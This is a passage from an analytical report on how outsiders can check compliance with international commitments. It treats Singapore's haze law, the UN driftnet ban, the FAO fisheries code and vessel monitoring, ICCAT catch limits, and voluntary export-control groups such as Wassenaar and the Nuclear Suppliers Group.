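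Singapore passed its Transboundary Haze Pollution Act in 2014, while Indonesia was still outside the treaty. The Act targets companies rather than governments, and it applies to fires abroad if their smoke pollutes Singapore. Unlike the treaty, it has a numerical trigger, which is met when the country's air-pollution index stays in the unhealthy range (101 or above) for at least 24 hours in any part of Singapore. A guilty company originally faced a fine of up to S$100,000 a day, capped at S$2 million.

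The drafters partly anticipated how hard attribution would be. If satellite and weather data show smoke moving from a fire towards Singapore during a haze episode, a court can presume that the fire contributed to the haze. It can also presume that the company shown on a concession map occupies the land. The company then has to prove otherwise, though it has several defences, including that someone acted without its knowledge or that it took reasonable steps to prevent and fight the fire.

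In 2015 the agency sent notices to six Indonesian companies, telling them to put out fires, stop any burning and submit plans. A company that ignored the notice faced no penalty. Four of the cases were still open in October 2026, and three of those companies were among the suspects again that year. Singapore had not yet prosecuted any company under the Act, according to CNA's *The challenges facing Singapore’s haze law* (2026). It is hard to argue that the Act had deterred these three companies, although being suspected again doesn't prove they were guilty.

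The agency had more leverage over companies in Singapore. On 23 October 2026 it demanded information from ten of them, including Wilmar International and two Asia Pulp & Paper companies. Representatives who ignored the demand risked a fine of up to S$5,000, a month in jail, or both. All ten acknowledged the demand within days. But Fu said enforcement was hard when an overseas company refused to comply and none of its officers entered Singapore.

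Parliament toughened the Act on 4 November 2026, raising the maximum fine to S$20 million. This multiplies the legal part of L by ten in the inequality g ≤ q × L. But the weaker term was q, here the chance that someone detects and proves the offence, since two rounds of notices had led to no prosecution. So the new powers over evidence probably matter more than the fine. Investigations had depended mainly on what companies were willing to hand over, but officials can now order a suspected firm to appoint a private assessor chosen by the officials (Hamzah and Begum, *Errant firms face $20m fine, blocked financial services under proposed changes*, 2026). Courts can also hear cases when the accused are abroad.

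Eco-Business' *Singapore eyes tenfold haze fines, supplier and bank curbs* reports that the company pays for the assessor and that the changes also cover the 2026 fires. Restrictions on a guilty firm's business dealings may hurt a large exporter more than the fine would. The changes do not give Singapore's officials a right to enter a plantation in Indonesia, and Fu told parliament that the law was "not a silver bullet" (CNA, *Enhanced haze law 'not a silver bullet', international cooperation remains crucial*, 2026).

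### A failure, or slow progress?

Critics such as Kittijarot can point to the 2026 haze, which came more than twenty years after the treaty took effect. Others, including Ong and Mahmood (2026) in *ASEAN has the tools to tackle the haze crisis*, argue that ASEAN doesn't need a new treaty and should use the institutions it has already built. This argument has some merit, since members have a common alert system and a regular conference to review the treaty, and Singapore and Indonesia now have a joint taskforce. The managerial school would expect such cooperation to improve compliance over time.

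The 2002 treaty declared that the coordinating centre "is hereby established" and gave it the job of receiving and analysing each member's fire data, but the centre had still not started work by November 2026. Indonesia, which is to host it, was still pressing other members that month to ratify a separate agreement on setting it up, as Tanamal reported in *Indonesia seeks stronger haze response ahead of ASEAN Summit* (2026). Singapore had only just said that it would ratify. The agreement takes effect sixty days after a sixth member deposits its ratification, according to EconoTimes' *ASEAN Leaders Discuss Business Activity Linked to Fire-Related Haze* (2026). At the Manila summit in November, the region's foreign ministers asked for the centre to start work sooner.

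At the same summit, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, asked for a regional platform to share information on companies behind the fires. *Regional platform to tackle haze among ways for ASEAN to manage differences* (Tham, 2026) reports that he suggested the taskforce with Indonesia could be the starting point. If members agreed to exchange ownership records and concession maps, the platform would address the steps at which investigations now fail. But ASEAN leaders had already adopted a plan to share maps in 2013, so the platform's usefulness depends on whether members actually provide the data.

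ASEAN has also pushed back its roadmap's target for a haze-free region from 2020 to 2030. Experts doubt that members will reach it without stronger enforcement and accountability, according to CNA's *Malaysia wants tougher ASEAN action on haze, but bloc faces familiar obstacles* (2026). Air-quality readings make the new target easy to check, but it applies to the whole region, so it doesn't establish which government has failed if the haze returns in 2031.

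Anyone with satellite data can see the heat, smoke and scars from the fires, but the treaty mostly asks governments to take measures and sets few amounts or deadlines. The maps and company records needed to assign responsibility are much less available to the public. Independent monitors can publish how much land burned, but nobody has the job of declaring a breach, so there is no official verdict on compliance.

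## Which fisheries pacts produced compliance that outsiders could check?

Two non-binding fisheries agreements from the 1990s were a call to stop using very large driftnets and a much broader code of conduct, and outsiders can check compliance with the first far more easily. The UN General Assembly called on all states in 1991 to stop fishing with these nets on the high seas, the waters beyond any country's 200-mile zone. The large driftnet fleets of the North Pacific mostly stopped. In 1995 the members of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted the Code of Conduct for Responsible Fisheries. Researchers later graded 53 fishing countries against it, and more than half failed.

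### A ban on one kind of net

A driftnet hangs upright from a line of floats and moves with the current, entangling fish, seabirds and marine mammals. When the UN General Assembly first addressed driftnet fishing, in Resolution 44/225 (1989), more than a thousand vessels were using large driftnets, some of them at least 48 kilometres long. The resolution recommended moratoria by mid-1992, but a region could avoid or lift its moratorium if the countries concerned took conservation measures based on a joint, "statistically sound" analysis. Outsiders would therefore have had to resolve the scientific questions before calling anything a breach.

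UN General Assembly Resolution 46/215 (1991) left out that exception. It called on states to halve their driftnet fishing effort by 30 June 1992 and stop completely by 31 December. Such resolutions are normally only recommendations, but Hewison (1994) argued in *The Legally Binding Nature of the Moratorium* that this one was binding.

Neither text specifies how long a net must be to count as "large-scale". US law set the threshold at 2.5 kilometres, and the European Union and several regional fisheries bodies use the same length. A crew can't easily hide a net that long in the water. Setting and hauling it also requires special gear that patrols can recognise on deck.

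### The threat behind the ban

Japan, Taiwan and South Korea were the main users of driftnets in 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japanese Argue Against Ban on Drift Nets*. By then the US Senate had approved a bill requiring the president to impose trade sanctions on countries that kept using them. In August the US commerce secretary had certified that South Korea and Taiwan were violating agreements to let the United States monitor their fleets. President Bush deferred sanctions but told Congress, in a message held by the George Bush Presidential Library, that he expected driftnet countries to plan to stop.

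The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Japan had given up its opposition in late November 1991 and promised to end driftnet fishing by the end of 1992, which angered its fishermen. South Korea had no immediate plans to follow. One of its diplomats told the newspaper that the country's ageing boats could be converted only to hauling garbage. Keeping the promise meant closing fisheries that these countries would otherwise have kept open.

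Japan made its announcement about a month before the General Assembly adopted the resolution, so the resolution can't have caused the decision by itself. The coming UN debate and the threat of sanctions both pushed Japan toward the decision, and we can't separate their effects. But the resolution did give the United States an internationally accepted standard to enforce, and Congress based its sanctions law on it.

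Under the U.S. Congress' *High Seas Driftnet Fisheries Enforcement Act* (1992), the commerce secretary identifies a country if there is "reason to believe" that its nationals or vessels use large driftnets on the high seas. That country's driftnet vessels then lose access to US ports, and the president must open talks within 30 days. If the talks have not succeeded after another 90 days, the president must order a ban on imports of the country's fish and sport-fishing equipment. If the ban has not worked within six months, the president may block other products too. In the inequality g ≤ q × L, the patrols raise the chance of detection (q) and the import ban raises the loss (L). Because the penalty falls on the country, US officials can avoid some of the attribution problem that stalled Singapore's haze cases.

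The United States used the law against Italy in March 1996. Italy agreed to measures to end its driftnet fishing and avoided an import ban, according to the National Marine Fisheries Service's *U.S. Actions Taken on Foreign Large-Scale High Seas Driftnet Fishing* (2016). Italian exporters still had to document that certain fish had not been caught with large driftnets on the high seas. The United States dropped this requirement in 2015, after six years had passed without a documented sighting and the Italian government had certified in a letter that no Italian vessel was involved. Campaigners continued to suspect Italy because they had seen large driftnets on its docks and on boats in port, though these sightings didn't show that anyone had used the nets on the high seas.

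### What the patrols found

The best records come from the North Pacific Anadromous Fish Commission (NPAFC), through which Canada, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States protect salmon on the high seas. According to NPAFC's *Detected and Apprehended HSDN Vessels*, patrols detected 50 vessels fishing for salmon with driftnets between 1993 and 2025 and caught 22 of them. They detected 37 of the 50 before 2000 and none after 2018.

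These figures leave out vessels fishing for other species, and the illegal fleet largely switched to squid, sharks and tuna. The National Marine Fisheries Service counted driftnet vessels of every kind and recorded 98 sightings in 2006, but no more than three a year from 2009 to 2016. Some of the 98 may be repeat sightings of the same ship. Japan also began autumn patrols in the far north-west of the area only in 2005, so the patrols may have found a fishery that already existed.

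A year without sightings is little evidence of compliance unless patrols were searching. NPAFC's *Enforcement Activities* records that patrols spent more than 1,400 ship-days at sea in 1993 and found six vessels using large driftnets. At that rate, patrols would have found about one in the 260 ship-days of 2024, so finding none that year is weak evidence. Several consecutive years without sightings are stronger evidence, especially now that patrols have satellite radar. The most convincing comparison is with 1989, when more than a thousand vessels worldwide used these nets openly. A large fleet would be hard to hide in the North Pacific today, where the US Coast Guard's 2016 operation identified 1,260 vessels and found none using a large driftnet.

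Some crews kept breaking the ban. In 2014 one crew dumped 3.3 kilometres of driftnet overnight before US officers investigated, but the officers found half a ton of salmon with net scars in the freezer. In 2018 the captain of a Chinese vessel, the Run Da, admitted to using driftnets up to 5.6 miles (9 kilometres) long, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Cutter Alex Haley returns from 90-day North Pacific Guard patrol* reports that inspectors found 80 tons of chum salmon on board. Chinese officers took part in that inspection, and China took the ship home for prosecution. On the high seas a vessel normally answers only to its flag state, the country where its owner registered it, so foreign officers need that country's consent to board. China could act quickly because a 1993 agreement places Chinese officials on US patrol ships.

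The same ban has worked much less well in the Indian Ocean. Iran reported 752 driftnet vessels operating outside its waters in 2009, and Pakistani crews routinely used nets of 10 to 12 kilometres, according to the National Marine Fisheries Service. The International Seafood Sustainability Foundation, an industry-backed conservation group, said that no driftnet fleet in the northern Indian Ocean complied with the UN ban. In 2009 the region's tuna commission, a treaty body, adopted its own ban on driftnets longer than 2.5 kilometres and promised to assess in 2012 whether it needed further measures. Members postponed the assessment by a year, and in 2014 it did not happen because nobody had included it in the budget proposal.

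The United States received no reports of illegal driftnet fishing in the Indian Ocean in 2014 or 2015. Given the size of the fleets a few years earlier, this probably reflects a lack of patrols rather than an end to the fishing. A US import ban would also have had little effect on Iran, since older sanctions had already closed most of the US market to it. Making the driftnet ban binding in the region solved neither problem. Even a private group could check compliance, though, once it had a ship in the right place. In 2016 the campaign group Sea Shepherd documented Chinese vessels using driftnets in the Indian Ocean, and China took action against some of them.

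### A code that covers almost everything

The FAO Code covers fisheries management, fish farming, trade, research and more. Under its article on management, for example, states should prevent or eliminate excess fishing capacity. To check whether a country has done this, an outsider needs to know how many boats it has, how much they can catch and how much fishing the stock can bear. Scientists can estimate all three, but a government can dispute each estimate, and the Code sets no deadline for eliminating the excess.

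*Safe Conduct?* (Pitcher, Kalikoski and colleagues, 2008) used 44 questions and data from 2003 to 2005 to score 53 countries' compliance with the management article. Together, these countries landed about 96 percent of the world's marine catch. The study separated each country's intentions, as shown by its laws and policies, from how well its management worked in practice. That distinction matters because a government can pass a good fisheries law and never send inspectors to enforce it. Tony Pitcher of the University of British Columbia and his colleagues published a commentary on the results in *Nature* in 2009.

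No country complied fully. Heilprin (2009) reported that only Australia, Canada, Iceland, Namibia, Norway and the United States scored above 60 percent. Twenty-eight countries, which together took more than 40 percent of the world's catch, scored below 40 percent, which the researchers graded as a fail. Twelve of those failed all or most sections of the assessment, according to Common Dreams (2009).

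Richer countries generally complied better, which the researchers attributed to greater resources and capacity. They suggested targeted aid for poor countries that wanted to comply, the remedy the managerial school would prefer. But Legal Planet's *Irresponsible fisheries* (2009) notes that compliance was disappointing among wealthy countries too, so a shortage of money can't explain all of the poor compliance.

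The scoring shows that outsiders can check a vague promise to some extent if they first turn it into definite questions, but the grade then depends on their choices. Two observers will usually agree about whether a ship has a 5-kilometre net in the water, but they may well disagree about whether a country's plan for cutting its fleet deserves a four or a six. A government that dislikes its grade can dispute the questions, because the Code's members never agreed to them. FAO itself tracks progress mainly through questionnaires that governments fill in about themselves.

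The scores can't show that the Code improved any country's behaviour. Norway and Iceland had strict catch limits before 1995 and would probably have scored well if FAO had never written a code. The scores also can't establish whether compliance would have reversed the collapse of fish stocks. Pitcher may be right that it would have; he told reporters he was confident that the world "would have turned the corner" if countries had complied, according to Global Issues' *Plenty of Blame for Collapsing Fish Stocks* (2009). The scores also describe fisheries management more than twenty years ago.

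### How to watch a fishing boat

Governments have several tools for checking rules about where vessels fish and what they catch. Each one leaves out something that another can supply.

A vessel monitoring system is an onboard unit that regularly reports the ship's position by satellite to its flag state, and often to a regional fisheries body. The data are usually confidential, but inspectors can use them to decide where to go. According to the *HSBI Overview* (2026) of the North Pacific Fisheries Commission (NPFC), four of the five governments that patrolled for it in 2025 asked for the data when planning patrols, and the five together reported 66 inspections. On one Korean patrol, officers used position data to find and board five foreign vessels, and found poor catch records or badly sorted and stored fish on four, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Coast Guard Detects Four Illegal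 Fishing Vessels in North Pacific*. The officers had to go on board to find these faults because position data don't show how a crew records or stores its catch.

The public mostly relies on a different system, the Automatic Identification System, through which ships broadcast their identity and position to avoid collisions. Countries differ on which ships must use it, and a crew can turn it off. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, published in Nature in 2024, compared these broadcasts with satellite images of coastal waters from 2017 to 2021. It found that 72 to 76 percent of the world's industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked.

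Someone using only public tracking data would therefore miss most of the fleet, and would miss more in some regions than in others. The broadcasts suggested that Asia and Europe had similar amounts of fishing, whereas the images showed seven in ten of the detected fishing vessels in Asia. The untracked vessels were not necessarily fishing illegally. Many had no legal duty to broadcast, as Global Fishing Watch's *Study reveals 75 percent of the world's industrial fishing vessels are hidden* acknowledges, and some may have been reporting to their own governments in confidence. The study also covered coastal waters, so the untracked share may be different on the high seas.

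Observers travel on fishing vessels and record what the crew catches and throws back. They can see a crew throw a dead turtle overboard, which no position signal or landing record would show. They can't report on trips they don't join, and a crew may behave better while an observer is watching. Some governments never set up the observer programmes they promise. In 2026 the United States cited Costa Rica for failing for years to keep its commitments to put observers on its longline vessels, which trail long lines of baited hooks (SeafoodNews, *US Identifies Costa Rica for IUU Fishing Over Longline Monitoring Failures*, 2026).

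Port inspectors can weigh the catch, examine the gear and read the ship's papers without sending a patrol out to sea. A treaty in force since June 2016 commits its members to inspect foreign fishing vessels and turn away those that fished illegally. But inspectors in port can't see discarded fish, and a crew can avoid them by transferring its catch to a cargo ship at sea.

Catch documents accompany fish from the vessel to the importer. Their main strength is that two sets of figures should match. In 1993, NPAFC members noticed from trade data that countries with no salmon of their own were exporting salmon to the European Union and Australia. They suspected that much of it came from illegal high-seas fishing, but the records could not identify the ships. Sellers can forge documents or mix illegal fish with legal fish, and the documents help only markets that require them. The United States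 runs such a programme for some imported species, but members of Congress and others doubt how well it keeps illegal fish out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Seafood Import Monitoring Program (SIMP)*.

Fisheries inspections can find potential violations without the public learning which vessels were responsible. On a two-month North Pacific patrol in 2026, a Canadian-led crew carried out 30 inspections and found 52 potential violations, including shark finning and misreported catch. The officers referred the cases confidentially to the flag states, which decide on any penalty, according to National Fisherman's *Shark finning, endangered species found in high seas boardings*.

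### A voluntary plan in Southeast Asia

In 2007 ministers from eleven countries, including Indonesia, Thailand, Vietnam and Australia, endorsed a voluntary regional plan of action against illegal fishing. The plan, which borrows many of its principles from the FAO Code, asks governments to improve their vessel registers, strengthen monitoring, control foreign vessels in their ports and share information. An outsider could check whether a register exists, but the plan sets no numerical target for reducing illegal fishing. The 2024 satellite study also found much of the world's untracked fishing around Southeast Asia, so independent monitors have less tracking data there than elsewhere.

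Members later took strong action, but probably not mainly because of the plan. From late 2014 Indonesia stopped foreign-built vessels from fishing in its waters and sank many boats that it caught poaching, under a national policy. Thailand overhauled its fisheries law and tightened vessel tracking and port checks after the European Union warned in 2015 that it might ban Thai seafood. The EU withdrew the warning in 2019. The threat of losing a large market is a much more likely explanation than the plan for the timing of Thailand's reforms. The plan may have helped officials in different countries work together, which is useful but hard to measure.

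### A treaty with a way out

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) can adopt catch limits that bind its members under a 1966 treaty. But a member that formally objects to a limit within the allotted time is not bound by it. Turkey has formally objected several times over its share of the bluefin tuna catch.

If ICCAT sets a country's limit at 1,000 tonnes and the country catches 1,400, it has broken a legal obligation unless it objected to the limit in time. If it did object, an outsider can look up the objection but has no breach to report. The driftnet resolution has no objection procedure, so a 5-kilometre driftnet on the high seas is contrary to it whichever country's flag the ship flies.

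Breaches of a catch limit are also harder to detect than driftnet use. One photograph can expose a driftnet vessel, but checking a country's annual limit requires landing figures for its whole fleet, which the country itself usually supplies. ICCAT can check those figures against trade documents, as it does for swordfish and bigeye tuna. But ICCAT (2025) lists several non-members that had caught tuna in the past and had not reported any figures for 2024.

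ICCAT has had some success with trade measures. In 1996 it called on its members to ban imports of bluefin tuna from Belize, Honduras and Panama, three non-members whose vessels were undermining its rules. Panama joined two years later, and members then lifted the ban on its bluefin. In 1999 ICCAT also recommended a ban against a member, Equatorial Guinea, which was catching bluefin without a quota. Getting a country to join doesn't guarantee better fishing practices, because a ship's owner can move it to the flag of a non-member.

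More recently, the United States has pressured ICCAT members on its own. In 2023 it gave negative certifications to fourteen countries that fished in ICCAT waters, because their rules for protecting sea turtles from longlines were weaker than its own. A negative certification can lead to port restrictions and import bans. Tunisia had adopted comparable rules by May 2025, and Spain and Côte d'Ivoire by June 2026, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Report on IUU Fishing, Bycatch, and Shark Catch* (2026).

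This is fairly good evidence that the threat changed national rules, since the US government had named the missing rules and reviewed documents showing that the three countries had adopted them. It doesn't show that fewer turtles died. The threat also doesn't always work. Mexico received negative certifications for illegal fishing in both the 2023 and 2026 reports.

### The five questions

| Question | Driftnet moratorium | FAO Code of Conduct |
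|---|---|---|
| What must the promiser do, and by when? | Halve large-scale driftnet fishing on the high seas by 30 June 1992 and end it by 31 December 1992 | Manage fisheries responsibly under many broad provisions, mostly without dates |
| What trace does the act leave? | Kilometres of floating net, special gear on deck, fish with net scars | Laws, fleet size, catch records and the state of fish stocks |
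| Who besides the promiser can see it? | Patrols, other crews and campaigners, if they are in the area | Researchers, where governments publish data |
| Who declares the result? | No UN body; the US government names countries under its own law | No official judge; Pitcher and colleagues graded 53 countries |
| Does anyone publish the result? | NPAFC publishes yearly counts, and the US government reports to Congress | The researchers published grades by country; FAO reports on members' own answers |

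The lack of an official judge matters less for the moratorium, because a patrol that photographs the net has settled most of the question.

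## What can members of voluntary export-control groups check about one another?

Export licensing leaves much less public evidence than driftnet fishing. When a government refuses to let a company sell sensitive equipment abroad, the main record is a file in its own licensing office, and other governments usually learn of the refusal only if it tells them. Since the 1970s, supplier countries have formed four groups that agree on which goods to control and exchange notices of the sales they refuse. These notices let members check some of one another's conduct, though less than the rules suggest. Outsiders can mainly check whether governments have put the agreed lists into law.

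### Four groups of suppliers

| Group | What prompted it | What it controls | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | India's nuclear test in 1974 | Nuclear materials and equipment, and dual-use goods that could help make a bomb | 48 in 2022, including Russia and China |
| Australia Group (1985) | Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran | Chemicals, germs, toxins and the equipment to produce them | 42 countries and the EU, without Russia or China |
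| Missile Technology Control Regime, MTCR (1987) | The spread of missile programmes | Missiles, large drones and their parts | 35 in 2022, including Russia but not China |
| Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) | The end of a Cold War embargo on communist countries | Conventional weapons and a wide range of dual-use goods | 42, including Russia but not China |

Brockmann recounts that the Australia Group began after a UN investigation found that Iraq had bought chemicals and equipment for its weapons from several Western states. India now belongs to every group except the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which was created in response to India's own nuclear test.

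The Cold War embargo committee, COCOM, let members block one another's sales of listed goods to communist countries. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it and admitted Russia and several other former targets, gives members no such veto. Its *Basic Documents* (2015) make the decision to allow or refuse a transfer the "sole responsibility" of each state. Members often compete for the same customers, and few governments would let a rival decide which contracts their companies may sign. The non-binding form also suits lists that go out of date quickly, because members can revise them every year without parliamentary ratification.

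Consensus lets any member, including the most powerful, block rules it dislikes. American officials interviewed for *Nonproliferation* (2002), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, said the consensus rule could work in their favour because it kept a group from adopting proposals the United States might oppose.

### One item, from list to licence

Corrosion-resistant reaction vessels can produce either pesticide or nerve agent, so the Australia Group puts them on its common list. Members agree on changes to the list by consensus, mostly at a meeting of licensing and policy officials. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) reports that they have occasionally made changes between meetings through a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes if nobody objects by a deadline.

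A group's control list doesn't bind manufacturers until their governments write it into national law. The European Union adopted one set of Wassenaar changes within three months, but the United States took fifteen months to adopt all of them. GAO warned that a buyer could exploit such gaps by ordering from the slowest member. The State Department knew of no case of this, but it couldn't rule it out because none of the groups systematically tracked how long members took.

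Suppose a trading firm orders a vessel from a manufacturer in Norland, an invented member of the Australia Group. The manufacturer applies for a licence, and Norland's officials look at the trading firm's record, the stated use and whether the firm can name the final user. They should refuse if they judge that the vessel is meant for a weapons programme or that there is a significant risk of diversion. No other member sees the application, and the group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) treat the decision as Norland's sovereign judgement.

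If Norland refuses, the group expects it to notify the other members so that the trading firm can't buy the vessel elsewhere. If the firm then tries Sudland, another invented member, Sudland may license an "essentially identical" export only after consulting Norland, unless the refusal has expired or Norland has withdrawn it. For equipment, "essentially identical" means the same or similar specifications and the same consignee, the party that receives the goods.

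This no-undercut rule has large gaps. Sudland has to consult Norland but doesn't need its permission. The rule doesn't cover refusals under "catch-all" powers, which let a government stop unlisted goods that may be going to a weapons programme. Read literally, it also doesn't cover a buyer that orders through a new front company, because that company is a different consignee. Sudland's officials may recognise the trick, but only if they know enough about the first order.

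Wassenaar has a weaker rule. If the firm were buying a sonar system from Wassenaar's list of sensitive items, Sudland could license the sale without consulting anyone. If another member had refused an essentially identical sale in the previous three years, Sudland would then have to tell the other members about the license. It should do so within 30 days and must do so within 60, so the sonar could already have been shipped when they found out.

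GAO compared the four groups' rules for dual-use goods in 2002:

| Rule | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Australia Group | MTCR | Wassenaar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report refusals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting | None | None | None | 60 days for sensitive items; twice-yearly totals for the rest |
| Consult before undercutting a refusal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, only notify afterwards |
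| Report approvals | No | No | No | Twice-yearly totals for sensitive items |

The three groups with a no-undercut rule did not collect records of the export approvals that would show whether members obeyed it. Wassenaar did collect such records, but US officials said the data were too aggregated to reveal an undercut. If Sudland licensed the vessel without telling Norland, Norland would probably find out only through intelligence, disclosure by the exporter or Sudland's admission.

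One State Department official defended the arrangement to GAO, saying that members were "self-policing" and that the rule rested on trust. But in May 2002 the US government had itself proposed that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group report their approvals, which would have let them compare two sets of records, as fisheries officials do with catch documents and trade figures. Other members worried about revealing commercial secrets.

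### Who reports refusals?

GAO counted 951 refusal notices across the four groups and found that three countries had sent 66 percent of them. The share of members that had never reported a refusal ranged from 45 percent in the group with the best record to 65 percent in the group with the worst.

These figures don't show how many members broke their promise. A member that has never sent a notice may have received no suspicious applications, approved sales that others would have refused, or refused some without reporting them. It may also have talked the exporter out of applying. Australia, France and Japan were among the governments that informally discouraged applications they expected to refuse, so there was no refusal to report and other members got no warning about the buyer. Other members can't tell these explanations apart without seeing the licensing files, and neither could GAO, which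 had no access to foreign licensing data.

It could examine American files. Although the United States reported a large share of all refusals, it had not notified the Australia Group of 27 licences it had refused for goods on the group's list, to buyers in countries such as China, India and Syria. Fifteen of these were for chemicals that can be used to make toxic agents. The State Department replied that it had no duty to report these refusals because the reasons for them were unrelated to chemical or biological weapons. Officials at the group's secretariat disagreed and said that members should report every refusal of a listed item.

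Late notices are also a problem. The chair of one group thought that even a month's delay gave a country plenty of time to find another supplier. GAO calculated that Wassenaar members sent only about 36 percent of their notices on time between 1997 and 2001. Wassenaar's secretariat objected that any analysis would be flawed until staff finished entering notices into a new database. The other three groups had no deadlines for notices.

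All these figures are more than twenty years old. Two of the groups had begun moving from paper to electronic notices by 2002, which has probably shortened some delays. An outside researcher can't repeat the count because Wassenaar members must keep the information they exchange, and any discussion of it, confidential. Even GAO, working for Congress, waited six months for documents on the Australia Group and the MTCR, partly because officials had to search drawers of paper files.

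### Three disputes over nuclear sales

Some exports are too big to hide, and these show what happens when members know about a sale. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has had an unusually definite rule. With a few exceptions, members may supply nuclear material and reactors only to countries that accept "full-scope safeguards", meaning inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at all their nuclear facilities. The rule exempts the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons but are outside the treaty, and neither accepts inspections at all its nuclear facilities.

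In December 2000, 32 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 34 members declared at a special meeting that Russia's planned shipment of fuel to India's Tarapur reactors would be inconsistent with its commitments, GAO reports. Inspectors had access to Tarapur but not to all of India's other facilities. Russia relied on an exception for safety and shipped the fuel in January 2001. Several governments and the EU sent diplomatic protests, and the United States publicly condemned the sale.

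The rule was clear, members knew about the shipment in advance, and nearly all of them agreed that it would break the rule. In the inequality g ≤ q × L, the chance of detection, q, was practically one, so better monitoring would have added nothing. L, the loss that follows detection, was missing. The 32 members' declaration was also not a ruling by the group, which decides by consensus and so would have needed Russia's agreement.

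Seven years later, in September 2008, the group agreed by consensus to exempt India from the rule. The United States, which had condemned the Tarapur shipment, asked for the exemption because it now wanted to sell nuclear technology to India. India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and open the civilian ones to inspectors, and it repeated its pledge not to test nuclear weapons. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand pressed for stricter conditions but eventually dropped their objections.

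After the exemption, members could sell India fuel under IAEA inspection without breaking the guidelines, even though India still had uninspected military facilities. A member's compliance record can therefore improve because the commitment became easier to meet. Supporters could argue that more of India's programme came under inspection than before. Critics could answer that India had received the main benefit of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without joining it. The small states could have vetoed the exemption, but only by resisting strong American pressure.

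Whether China could sell Pakistan more reactors under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines depended on an older agreement between the two countries that outsiders couldn't read. When China joined the group in 2004, it had already built one reactor at Chashma in Pakistan and had just signed a contract for a second. The guidelines let new members complete contracts they had signed before joining. Around 2010, China agreed to supply two more reactors, arguing that the older agreement covered them. The United States said these went beyond the projects China had disclosed on joining, so China needed an exemption like India's.

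China never obtained an exemption, and the group never formally found a breach. The two reactors started up in 2016 and 2017. China then built two much larger ones near Karachi, and work on another at Chashma began at the end of 2024. The IAEA inspects the reactors that China supplied, so these sales are not secret weapons deals. But satellite pictures can't show whether the older agreement covered a reactor, and China had not published the agreement's full terms. India's exemption probably also weakened the other members' case, since Pakistan could ask why its neighbour deserved better treatment.

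### Do the lists change what countries do?

The groups have done better at spreading a common standard. Outsiders can check this part of the promise fairly easily by comparing governments' published export laws with the groups' lists.

Non-members have adopted the lists too. Many countries outside the Australia Group use its lists in their export controls, according to the Australia Group (2026). In 2025 Albania and Montenegro formally declared that they would follow the group's guidelines, the first countries to do so since Kazakhstan in 2015. The European Union combines the lists of all four groups in a regulation that binds every EU member, including Cyprus, which doesn't belong to Wassenaar. A company in Cyprus can therefore break the law by exporting an item that its government had no chance to discuss at Wassenaar.

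In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which legally requires every state to control exports that could help someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution contains no detailed list of goods, and governments that needed one could copy the voluntary groups' lists. Many countries may therefore have written export laws because of a binding duty, but much of the content of those laws comes from the voluntary groups.

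Putting the list into law also doesn't guarantee that officials apply it. Argentina joined Wassenaar in 1996 but had no controls on dual-use goods in force until June 2000. US officials thought Russia still lacked an effective system in 2002, years after it joined three of the groups. Members can also add exceptions. On paper, the United States had the same threshold as Wassenaar for controlling fast computers, but in January 2002 it announced that it would let exporters send computers almost seven times as powerful to countries such as China and Russia without a licence. Several members accused it of acting alone. Eight months later, Wassenaar raised its own threshold to the American level.

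It is harder to establish whether the controls stopped anyone from acquiring weapons. State Department officials credited the MTCR with helping to end missile programmes in Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, South Africa and Taiwan. But governments were also using diplomacy, sanctions and treaties, and GAO concluded that nobody could attribute such successes to the groups alone. The State Department also wrote that weapons programmes were getting most of their listed goods from non-members such as China and North Korea. This is some evidence that members had become harder to buy from, but also that determined buyers had found other suppliers.

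### Russia's veto and the controls outside Wassenaar

Russia was already blocking some proposals in 2002, including one to add more information to refusal notices. Its invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made agreement much harder in the three groups that both countries belong to. Russia held the MTCR's rotating chair at the time, and most other members stopped working with it. Neither the MTCR nor the Nuclear Suppliers Group could agree on a public statement after its 2022 annual plenary. Wassenaar could still publish one, Brockmann explains, because its chair issues the statement without everyone's approval.

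Additions to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists need every member's approval. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, attributes the group's failure to agree on several new items to a Russian veto. Quantum computing was one of the disputed subjects. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, an overview by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, notes that governments had begun controlling quantum computing nationally by the end of 2024 because the group had not reached consensus.

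Russia did not block everything. Members updated the lists in 2024, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that at the December 2025 plenary they revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors and seabed-surveying equipment, among others, and dropped some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The next plenary was due in December 2026.

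Governments that wanted to control the items Russia had blocked could still do so by changing their own laws. Britain, France, Spain, Canada, Japan and the United States, among others, adopted similar national controls, mostly in 2023 and 2024. The United States also gave other countries a reason to match its rules by letting exporters send many of the newly controlled goods without a licence to countries with equivalent controls.

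In September 2025 the European Commission added quantum computers, chip-making equipment and advanced computing chips to the EU list, including items that Wassenaar had been unable to adopt. It updated the list again a year later, and the Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the new entries include tools for inspecting the masks used in extreme ultraviolet chip-making. The Commission drew on 2025 decisions by Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It also included "additional commitments" that EU members had accepted within Wassenaar.

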